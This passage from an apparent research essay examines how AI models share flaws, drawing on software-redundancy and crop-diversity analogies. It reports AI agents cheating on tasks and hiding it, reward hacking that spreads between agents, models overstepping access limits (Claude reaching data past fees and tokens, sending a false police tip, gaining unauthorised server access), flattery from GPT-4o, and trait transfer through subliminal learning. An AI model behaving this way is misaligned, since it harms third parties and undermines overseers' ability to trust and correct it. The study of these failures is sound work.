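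The students hadn't picked up these mistakes from each other. All the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had identified by then involved programs from both universities, on opposite sides of the country. When asked which parts of the problem were hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation that programs fail together because some inputs are harder than others. Testing may have made the overlap worse, since ordinary slips are easy to catch and the faults that remain are more likely to come from common misconceptions.

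Cost was long the main objection to N-version programming. Language models have made programs much cheaper to produce, and *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog The Shape of Code, reports that people have started generating many versions from one specification. But if one model writes all the versions, they are less independent than those written by 27 students, because the model can make the same mistake in every version.

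### Objections to the experiment

Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described it inaccurately. They had already addressed several likely objections in their original paper.

One objection is that students are not professionals. Most of the 27 had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees. However, the most experienced real-time programmer among them, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program with several of the same faults as other people's. Another objection is that a million random inputs are unrealistic. Knight and Leveson replied that each input represented an unusual radar event, and that a million such events would take about twenty years if one occurred every ten minutes.

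The programs were also short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and all solved the same geometric problem. Knight and Leveson accepted that the result might not extend to other programs. They thought the small size was realistic, because few projects could afford to write a whole large system several times and most would duplicate only the critical parts. They counted a joint failure whenever two programs were wrong on the same input, even if their wrong answers differed. The Gothenburg signals would have turned red if the answers differed, so the count overstates the danger for a system that can stop safely when its programs disagree.

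These objections limit how far the exact numbers apply elsewhere more than they weaken the main finding. To defend the assumption that versions fail independently, a critic would need to show that professionals working on larger programs don't share misconceptions, and the little evidence available at the time suggested that they do. Knight and Leveson cite a report that engineers had found common faults in about half of the European systems that used redundant software.

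### Weaknesses shared by operating systems

Knight and Leveson's programs differed only because different people wrote them. Operating systems can differ much more, because their developers often start from different code and make different design decisions. Garcia, Bessani and colleagues studied how much protection this gives against attackers in *OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* (2011). Using about 15 years of records from the National Vulnerability Database, a US government list of known security weaknesses, they counted how many weaknesses in 11 operating systems appeared in more than one. Several combinations shared few weaknesses. They concluded that running different operating systems may well make an overall system harder to break into, and they extended the work in *Analysis of operating system diversity for intrusion tolerance* (2013).

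The finding applies to particular combinations, so someone who picks a second operating system at random may get much less protection than someone who checks the records first. It is more favorable to diversity than Schneier's view that two systems are little better than one. But it is weaker evidence than an experiment, because the database contains only reported weaknesses and nobody measured how often attackers broke into two systems with the same method. A single shared weakness, if serious, can also be enough to let an attacker into both systems.

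### Separate labs with similar specifications

Mixing varieties protected rice from blast much better than separate authorship protected the students' programs from joint failure, at least compared with what engineers had hoped for. The percentages aren't comparable, because one measures disease on a plant and the other counts wrong answers, but the methods clearly differed. Zhu's team chose varieties that they knew reacted differently to blast, and even so some of the combinations they tried didn't control the disease. Knight and Leveson chose different people and gave them the same instructions. The East German mixtures were in between, because their varieties differed in many genes but often had the same resistance.

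AI labs that train separate models toward similar specifications are closer to the 27 students. The programming experiment suggests that their models would fail together less often than copies of one model, but much more often than if their failures were independent, and mostly on questions that are hard for everyone. The 19-fold improvement can't be carried over to AI models because it applies to short programs about geometry, and models with overlapping training data could do considerably worse.

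The experiment also leaves out errors in the specification itself. The students' specification was unusually good, because another research group had used an earlier version and Knight and Leveson had corrected its ambiguities. They judged that it had caused none of the shared faults they described. If the specification had been wrong, every program that followed it would have been wrong, including the reference program, and the experiment would have counted the wrong answers as successes. Labs that train toward similar documents have the same problem with errors those documents share.

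Rewriting the document in different words may not help much. In an earlier experiment, John Kelly and Algirdas Avizienis gave programmers specifications in three different specification languages, but the same person had written all three. They found 21 related faults. Knight and Leveson called this independence "syntactic only". Two AI companies could likewise write very different documents that contain the same mistake, such as one about how far a model should defer to its user.

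The crop trials suggest choosing a backup model that lacks a specific flaw of the main model. If the main model flatters its users, the operator can test other models and pick one that doesn't, much as Danish regulators required different sources of mildew resistance. This works only for flaws that people already know how to test for. Breeders could expose their varieties to known strains of mildew, but Hooker's 1963 comparison of maize cytoplasms found nothing because he didn't have race T. For unknown flaws, the best guide is probably broad difference in design and training. Knight and Leveson recommended studying common faults and changing designs to remove them, as hardware engineers do, instead of relying on chance to make programs different.

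No experiment can establish that very rare failures are independent, as Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* for software that must almost never fail. If two AI models never fail together in a million random tests, the true rate could still be as high as three joint failures per million conversations at 95% confidence, or 3,000 in a billion.

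## Tests of how alike AI models are and what they inherit

AI models are easy to compare because public leaderboards already hold the answers that hundreds of them gave to the same questions. Knight and Leveson, by contrast, had to recruit 27 students to write programs before they could count how often the programs failed together. The leaderboard answers mostly reveal shared errors, which are weak evidence about what the models value because they may come from ignorance or a confusing question. Fewer tests measure values, and their results are mixed.

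### The same wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. They took answers to multiple-choice questions from two leaderboards, Stanford's HELM (71 models) and Hugging Face's (349 models). They also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions.

Two good models will agree on most questions because both are right, so the group looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and measured how often they chose the same wrong answer. On HELM, they did so 60% of the time. Each HELM question has three wrong answers, so models picking among them at random would have agreed 33% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the models agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% expected by chance.

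Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more than others. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. On HELM, having the same developer raised a pair's agreement by about 2 percentage points, while one standard deviation of extra accuracy in either model raised it by more than 5. This makes it harder to use one leading model to check another, since the most accurate models are the most likely to share a mistake.

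Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, a model from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, compared with 97% for two Llama models with a known common ancestor. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the Google and Writer models. Agreement that close is hard to explain without a common source, so comparing errors might help outsiders find links between models that companies haven't disclosed.

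The group also simulated the effects of shared errors. When one model marked other models' answers, it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself, so it overrated models less accurate than itself. In a simulated job market, each of 20 firms interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If the firms' rankings had been unrelated, 0.3% of applicants would have had no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% had none. If all the firms had used the same model and the same job description, 75% would have had none. Some of the 20% may have been poor candidates whom any competent recruiter would reject, so the figure doesn't measure shared mistakes alone.

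### Agreement that comes from hard questions

Unrelated models can fail together because some inputs are harder than others, the same reason Eckhardt and Lee gave for programs. If two models take a test of 100 questions, 50 might be easy enough that neither model misses any, while each model misses 60% of the 50 hard ones, independently of the other. Each model then gets 30% of the whole test wrong. If their errors were independent across the whole test, both would be wrong on about 9 questions, since 30% of 30% is 9%. Instead, both are wrong on about 18, because 60% of 60% of 50 is 18. Their errors have a correlation of 0.43 across the whole test, even though they are independent on the hard questions.

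Hard questions can also make unrelated models choose the same wrong answer. If three quarters of wrong guesses go to one misleading option and the other two wrong options split the rest equally, two unrelated models that are both wrong will match about 59% of the time (0.75² + 2 × 0.125²), which is almost exactly the HELM figure.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed both leaderboards with this in mind. Nikhil Garg had worked on the earlier study, and Manish Raghavan on the hiring model in which a better algorithm leaves firms worse off. They used item response theory, which educational testers developed to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of candidates together. In its simplest form, the chance that model j gets item i right is

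σ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ),

where θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the item is, a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and σ turns the total into a probability. The group treated every answer option as a separate item, so the method could allow for tempting wrong answers. They then compared each model's results with these predictions. Whatever agreement remained is the residual correlation, the part that difficulty doesn't explain.

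When all items were treated as equally difficult, the models looked strongly correlated, as Kim's group had found. Once difficulty was allowed to vary, most of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

Concluding that the models are independent would be a mistake, because the method estimates difficulty only from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions that expose it will look hard, and the method will attribute the shared errors to difficulty. Jo and colleagues showed this by analysing OpenAI's models alone. Those models appeared to have almost nothing in common beyond ability, but their similarity emerged as the researchers added models from other developers. The researchers also proved that a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain away any amount of agreement. An analyst therefore has to decide in advance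 what to count as independence, rather than derive it from a statistic.

The HELM results could mean either that the models were nearly independent or that they were so alike that the method missed it. The Hugging Face models formed two clusters, which had little to do with overall accuracy or strength in particular subjects and more closely matched the models' origins, such as their contributor and model family. So there is some monoculture among those models, though less than the raw 42% suggests.

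When an operator uses one model to catch another's mistakes, 18 joint failures are 18 missed mistakes, whatever caused them. The cause matters only for choosing a remedy, because a model with different training may not share the others' blind spot but will still have trouble with hard questions.

A raw correlation between models' forecasting errors can overstate how alike the models are. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked older versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro describes the three as a single oracle with noise. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Any forecaster who hedges will therefore be too low on events that happen and too high on events that don't, and two people who answered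 50% to every question would have a correlation of exactly 1. Spiro notes that correlations among human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3, which is some reason to think the models are alike, but that range comes from earlier research, and the study didn't adjust for how hard each question was.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, a 2026 study, compares language models used as graders to another kind of AI judge and finds that both make many of the same errors. Shared training might explain this, but so might disagreement among the human raters whose marks counted as correct. If those marks are inconsistent, two sound judges will both appear wrong. The data were not sufficient to distinguish between these explanations.

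### Preferences and open-ended answers

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tried to measure models' values by asking which of two possible outcomes they preferred. From many such choices they calculated a utility for each outcome, which is higher the more a model prefers it. Larger models chose more consistently, and their utilities were more like each other's. The group suggested that overlapping training data could be the reason.

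This is the closest thing to direct evidence that values converge as models improve, and it concerns preferences rather than mistakes. It has two weaknesses. First, inconsistent answers from small models add noise to their utilities, which makes the models look less alike. Some of the convergence could therefore come from larger models answering more consistently, even if their preferences are no more similar. Second, a forced choice between two sentences may not predict what a model does when it has a real task and tools to carry it out.

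Models also give similar answers to questions with no right answer. Jiang and colleagues (2025) called this an "artificial hivemind" in their paper of that name. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests of the kind people send to chatbots and compared many models' replies. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, nearly all the replies compared time to either a river or a weaver. People also compare time to a river, so some of this similarity is ordinary cliché. But Kim's group cites separate work which found that language models' responses to creative tasks resemble each other much more than people's do.

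The finding is about metaphors, which are neither errors nor values. It matters for values only if the models also give similar answers when asked for moral or political advice. People who asked another model for a second opinion would then get any slant the models share.

### Where models' values differ

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues looked for disagreement among twelve leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a model to favour one worthwhile aim over another, and the models' responses differed sharply in more than 70,000 cases. Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, Gemini models gave more weight to emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok favoured efficiency.

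OpenAI's models disagreed on some requests even though they share a value specification, and they were more likely to violate the specification on those requests. Models trained to follow the same document can evidently still behave differently where the document is unclear or its principles conflict.

These results are compatible with Mazeika's. Most of Mazeika's outcomes are not dilemmas, and nearly any model that has learned from human writing will prefer the better of two very unequal outcomes. Zhang's group chose the cases where models were least likely to agree, so their 70,000 cases don't show how often models disagree in ordinary use. They are still evidence against the view that imitation between companies has produced a single set of values, and they fit Rohin Shah's prediction that systems with similar algorithms could learn different things from later training.

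The security company Gray Swan measured conduct more directly. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Agents are AI systems that take actions, such as editing files, as well as writing replies. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report this. The table gives average cheating rates over 25 scenarios for some of the 20 models.

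| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cheating of this kind is closer to a flaw in values than to a lack of ability, because a more skilful agent could cheat better. Models from the same developer can also behave differently. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, and Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. Estimating monoculture by counting companies would treat each of these pairs as one system.

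The smaller gaps in the table may not be real, because Faisal reports that the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. A model's rank on cheating also doesn't reliably indicate its other traits. For example, Google's newest models were among the best in a separate test of resisting hidden instructions planted in the material they were reading. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it sells private ones to AI developers.

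Average cheating rates don't show whether two models share a flaw. If Opus 5.5 cheats in 4.1% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, they could be cheating in the same scenarios or in entirely different ones, and monoculture risk depends on how much those scenarios overlap. Gray Swan publishes its results for each test environment, so someone could check the overlap.

No developer seems to have eliminated cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the British government's AI Security Institute gave cybersecurity tasks to five leading models. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) describes cheating as a difficult problem for developers who rely on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for achieving a result.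 If an imperfect check decides the reward, training can reward a model for fooling the check. This looks like a common cause that could affect every lineage, but the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% suggests that developers can reduce cheating a lot without abandoning reinforcement learning.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Similar conduct may come from similar training, but a model can also acquire a trait from another model. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found a surprising way for this to happen, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the standard experiment:

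1. The researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love some animal, such as cats.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of random numbers.
3. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. They train a second model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

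When asked for its favorite animal, the student model often names the teacher's. In Cloud's best-known case, a student whose teacher favored owls chose owls about 60% of the time, up from 12% before it trained on the teacher's numbers. Another teacher had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code, and students trained only on numbers it generated also picked up some of that malice.

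Cloud's group found that this generally worked only if the teacher and student had the same base model. They offered a mathematical reason. If both start with the same weights and the teacher's special training shifts its weights by a small amount, Δ, the teacher's output on any prompt changes by about JΔ, where J measures how strongly each weight affects the output. A student that learns to match this output shifts its own weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. The dot product of the two shifts is a positive multiple of |JΔ|², which can't be negative, so the student's shift can't point away from the teacher's.

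So the student's weights never move against the teacher's, even if the prompt has nothing to do with the trait. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds. The argument covers only a small step and gives the direction of the change but not its size.

Later experiments show that transfer is much stronger when teacher and student share a base model, but it can happen without one. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used Pythia, a family of small research models that includes several versions trained with different starting weights or with the training data in a different order. They compared each student with control students that had learned from a teacher with no special preference. The table shows how often a student developed a stronger preference than any control, and the typical size of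 the increase when it did.

| What teacher and student shared | Students that beat every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The increase is the percentage-point rise in the probability of naming the animal. When teacher and student shared neither starting weights nor data order, transfer was usually negligible, but it reached 61 points in one run, so different starting weights don't always prevent transfer. Traits also passed between Pythia and OLMo, a model family with a different architecture, in 14% of runs, with a median increase of 2.5 points.

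Larger models show a similar gap. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes training a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number sequences from a Qwen model that favored cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while the Llama student showed only a small but clear preference for them. Each setting had only one main run.

An ability can pass between models in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen teacher had learned to count letters in words with 97.6% accuracy. After a student from the same model trained on the teacher's answers to unrelated requests, its accuracy rose by 16.8 points. When the researchers restricted training to one part of the network in both models, the student reached 59.8%, a gain of 32.5 points. A student from Nvidia's Nemotron family scored 9.5%, about the same as its control (9.3%). This result concerns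 a skill, not values, but it suggests that the base model matters for the transfer of more than favourite animals.

Nief and colleagues think the effect is too fragile to pass on traits reliably. They found it only when they trained students with LoRA, which saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and learning a small set of adjustments to add to them. The effect faded if they allowed too few or too many adjustments, and vanished when they retrained all the weights. It also depended on context. One student answered "wolves" 50% of the time when the test began with the same standing instructions as the training, but 13% of the time without them.

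Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they retrained all the weights, though in a model with only 160 million parameters, so the effect is not due solely to LoRA. Its importance in large models after ordinary training is still uncertain. Even an effect that appeared only with LoRA could reach many open models, because LoRA is a common way to customise them.

For value lineages, the practical concern is the many models that developers adapt from one base. If a company trains its customised Qwen model on text from somebody else's customised Qwen model, removing every objectionable sentence from that text might not remove the objectionable trait. The same filtering would probably work better if the company had started from a different base model. This is uncertain because numbers are an unusually narrow channel for passing on traits. Both Tang and colleagues and *Regularization Amplifies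 Subliminal Learning* cite experiments in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary language, even after filtering.

Unfiltered distillation can pass on traits through the text itself, without a hidden channel. A student with any base model can learn to flatter by training on flattering answers. So when one company trains on a rival's outputs, a different base model offers very little protection against traits that appear in those outputs, though it offers some against traits that don't.

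### Cheating that spreads by example

Subliminal learning changes a student's weights, but an agent can also pick up bad conduct from another agent it works with while its weights stay the same. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past the test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or report the fault.

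Agents running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna model broke the rule 7% of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record of each member's code, marked as accepted or rejected. In these teams, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

A single example was enough for a large change, as a further experiment with three OpenAI models shows.

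| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The 44% is much higher than the 7% for agents working alone. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Among agents with an empty record, 30 of 68 working alone cheated when given that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 in teams that were not given it.

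Vaid argues that agents treat acceptance as permission. Agents did copy the same cheat much more often when it was labeled "accepted" than when it was labeled "rejected" or had no label. But most agents copied even a rejected cheat, so the example must also have taught them a method. In another experiment, an AI reviewer let through only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats in the record went on to cheat. A company that relies on catching bad work may therefore still spread it if other agents can read what the reviewer caught.

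The habit largely faded outside the original conversation. When an agent that had seen an accepted cheat moved to a new problem in the same conversation, it cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier one's notes, it cheated 39% of the time. An operator can remove a bad example by starting a new conversation, but doing so does not remove a trait in the weights.

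These experiments test values in the relevant sense, because they measure whether an agent keeps to a rule that it could follow. They also show a cascade that depends on agents sharing a disposition. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. But it was the only Anthropic model in the study, and Vaid cites other research in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. As with Gray Swan's rates, the particular model seems to matter more than the company.

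Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, all running gpt-5.6-luna, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. None of the work was labelled. Cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the rest cheated 2% of the time. On a second problem nobody cheated, so the spread depended on the problem as well as the agents.

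The planted honest agents are roughly comparable to the resistant hybrids in Yunnan's rice fields, but they offered less protection. An honest agent that quietly submits correct code may even encourage cheating, because its neighbours see it fail the faulty test. In a separate experiment with no cheats in view, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none of those shown an empty record. But when honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, cheating in the networks reached 12% after three rounds instead of 30%.

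Vaid did not test networks that mixed different models. Adding Claude Opus 5.5 agents to a team of gpt-5.6-luna agents would give the team some members that resist copying, but whether the Claude agents protected the others would probably depend on whether they could tell the others about the fault.

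## Flaws that reached all users of a deployed AI model

Vaid's agents cheated in an experiment designed to elicit cheating. A few flaws have also reached the public, because everyone who used a product was using the same model. Developers have explained some of these flaws in detail. The best documented case is the April 2025 update that caused OpenAI's GPT-4o to flatter its users.

### The rewards behind the flattery

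ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Fewer people than that probably used the flawed model, since it was in full use for only about four days. In a later account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it also supported delusions.

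OpenAI trains a base model on examples of ideal replies, then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a request, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. How much each signal counts affects what the model learns.

The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the model's memory of earlier conversations, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

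An invented example shows how a model can learn flattery without anyone deciding to reward it. Suppose a frank reply to a bad business plan scores 8 on the main reward and 5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If the main reward counts for 90% of the total and user approval for the rest, the frank reply scores higher, 7.7 to 6.3. If the main reward counts for 60%, the flattering reply scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8.

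OpenAI's value specification, the Model Spec, was not at fault, since it already had a section against sycophancy, but it didn't protect users from a mistake in training. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". OpenAI's two accounts give no sign that the update affected other companies' models, but a rival that gave users' votes too much weight could have produced the same flaw independently.

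### Tests that relied on the same votes

Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests of ability and personality. Safety tests focused on harm that malicious users could do, a category that doesn't include flattery. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests required for release measured it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style.

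OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The company released the update based on their response, and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial with users was a weak check because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and training had just rewarded the model for getting good ratings in those votes. The update would probably have done well in the trial whether its replies were better or only more flattering. A staged release would have limited the CrowdStrike failure because a crashed computer is obviously a failure. A small group of users did try the AI update first, but they approved of it, which helped the flaw reach everyone else.

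OpenAI has since added sycophancy to its release tests, which helps against a known flaw. It has also promised to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user trials look good. That might help against an unknown flaw, if the experts' vague unease is strong enough for someone to act on it.

### Restoring the earlier version

The repair took less than a week:

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
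|---|---|
| 24–25 April | OpenAI released the update |
| 26–27 April | Staff monitored early use and concluded that something was wrong |
| Late on 27 April | OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery |
| 28 April | OpenAI began restoring the previous version |
| 29 April | Free users had the earlier version back, and paying users were due to follow that day |

The last row comes from The Decoder (2025), which cited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI spent about 24 hours on the full rollback to avoid causing new problems. Meanwhile, the new system prompt eased the problem for every user without changing the weights.

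OpenAI could act this quickly because it had kept the old model and ran ChatGPT on its own servers. If the same flaw had been in an open-weight model, each company running a copy would have had to replace it. The old GPT-4o was a limited reserve line because it came from the same value lineage, so restoring it could remove only flaws that the update had introduced.

The flaw was also easy to notice. The model's manner changed within days, so people could compare it with the version they had used the week before. OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since its launch in May 2024. If each had made it a little more flattering, users would have had no sudden change to complain about. Willison (2025), a software developer who had called the first account "relatively thin", compared the second to a good outage report, but for a fault in the model's personality.

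### A habit that passed between versions

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless flaw that built up gradually. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's replies rose by 175%. OpenAI found the increase while investigating users' complaints that the model was overfamiliar, because a safety researcher who had seen the word in a few replies asked colleagues to check for it too. The increase didn't seem alarming, and OpenAI looked for the cause only after GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins even more often.

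OpenAI traced the goblins to "Nerdy", an optional personality that told the model to be playful. Nerdy replies were 2.5% of all ChatGPT replies but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so a Nerdy reply had, on average, about 78 times as many as any other reply. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, the reward it had designed for this personality tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

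OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which the reward made creatures more common in the model's output, some of that output became training examples, and training on those examples made creatures even more common. The examples for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

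In March 2026 OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. That model never had a Nerdy option, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI added an instruction suppressing them in Codex, its coding tool. By then the habit had lasted more than five months and through several versions, while the flattery had lasted only days.

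A model's values could spread the same way as its habit of mentioning goblins. A reward meant for one setting changed the model's behaviour in others, and training a successor on its output passed the change on. In laboratory studies, researchers had deliberately given a teacher model a trait to see whether a student model would inherit it, whereas OpenAI passed on a trait by accident in its main product. OpenAI could find the goblins by searching for the word, although word searches still required some judgement because most mentions of frogs were legitimate. No list of words would pick out flattering answers from a training set.

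### Claude's workarounds on real websites

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published a report on things its Claude models had done during tests and internal use, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It covers four kinds of conduct:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites;
- getting around a fee or an access token to reach data;
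- using link-shortening services to evade limits on Claude's own tool for fetching web pages.

*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that one of the servers belonged to a university and one of the databases to a state agency whose fee Claude didn't pay. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal and called most of the conduct "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it couldn't finish a task as given. Like GPT-4o's flattery, this is a flaw in values rather than skill.

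The case that drew the most attention involved Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had asked it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and on 18 July one of these was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, in which the model claimed to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page had no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it hadn't ruled out forms. The tip therefore looks more like a failure of honesty than a case of persistence, and the gap in the instructions seems to have let it reach the police.

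Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that they criticised the company for taking two months, though the two dates are nearly twelve weeks apart. Nobody had been harmed. Most of the cases went unnoticed until a review of old transcripts that Anthropic had begun in July.

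Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring reliably catches such conduct. It also said it was changing its training. Cutting off access prevents further harm from tests but leaves the disposition in the models, so this repair was less complete than OpenAI's rollback.

It is uncertain how far this disposition extends. Customers use the same Haiku 4.5 model, but the report is about tests and internal use, and Rijo notes that it gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs with one. Other Claude models have done worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published a month earlier, describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, one of them involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. But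 one outside partner had built all four tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. This common cause outside the models makes the cases weaker evidence of a shared flaw in values.

OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models in September, according to Fortune. These reports and the British tests in which all five leading models cheated suggest that Claude is not the only model that works around obstacles. It is hard to say more because each company decides what to look for and what to publish.

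### When the reviewer is the same kind of model

Anthropic's September report also shows how hard it is to find such incidents afterwards. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four break-ins. The fourth was in transcripts that this scan had missed, and staff discovered the gap while preparing files for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

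Using Claude to review Claude creates the risk described in the monoculture argument. Claude found all four known break-ins again, which is good evidence that it can recognise a serious one. This is weaker evidence about milder conduct, such as filling in a form that it should have left alone, because the line is less clear and a shared disposition could affect where the reviewer draws it. Anthropic could hardly have used human reviewers for everything at this scale, but it could have given a sample to another company's model.

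Users noticed the flattery because the model's manner changed suddenly, and the goblins stood out because the word is odd. Most of Claude's workarounds were found only because Anthropic reviewed old transcripts. A flaw that had been in a model since its first release, and that users liked, might go unnoticed, and a review could miss it if nobody knew to look for it. If every leading model had the flaw, users couldn't discover it by switching. Published incidents therefore can't show how many flaws deployed models share. They probably also make shared flaws look easier to repair than they are, because companies can only repair the ones they find.

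None of these incidents was catastrophic, but that is also limited reassurance. In April 2025 ChatGPT mostly gave advice, which people could ignore. The same sycophancy would be more dangerous in an agent that can move money or delete files.

### People whom every system fails

Researchers can avoid depending on complaints by giving many deployed systems the same cases. Connor Toups and colleagues did this in 2023, before chatbots dominated the market. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes how they used records of nine commercial systems from providers such as Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Three of the systems analysed text, three analysed images and three analysed speech. The records contained 1.7 million data points from 2020 to 2022.

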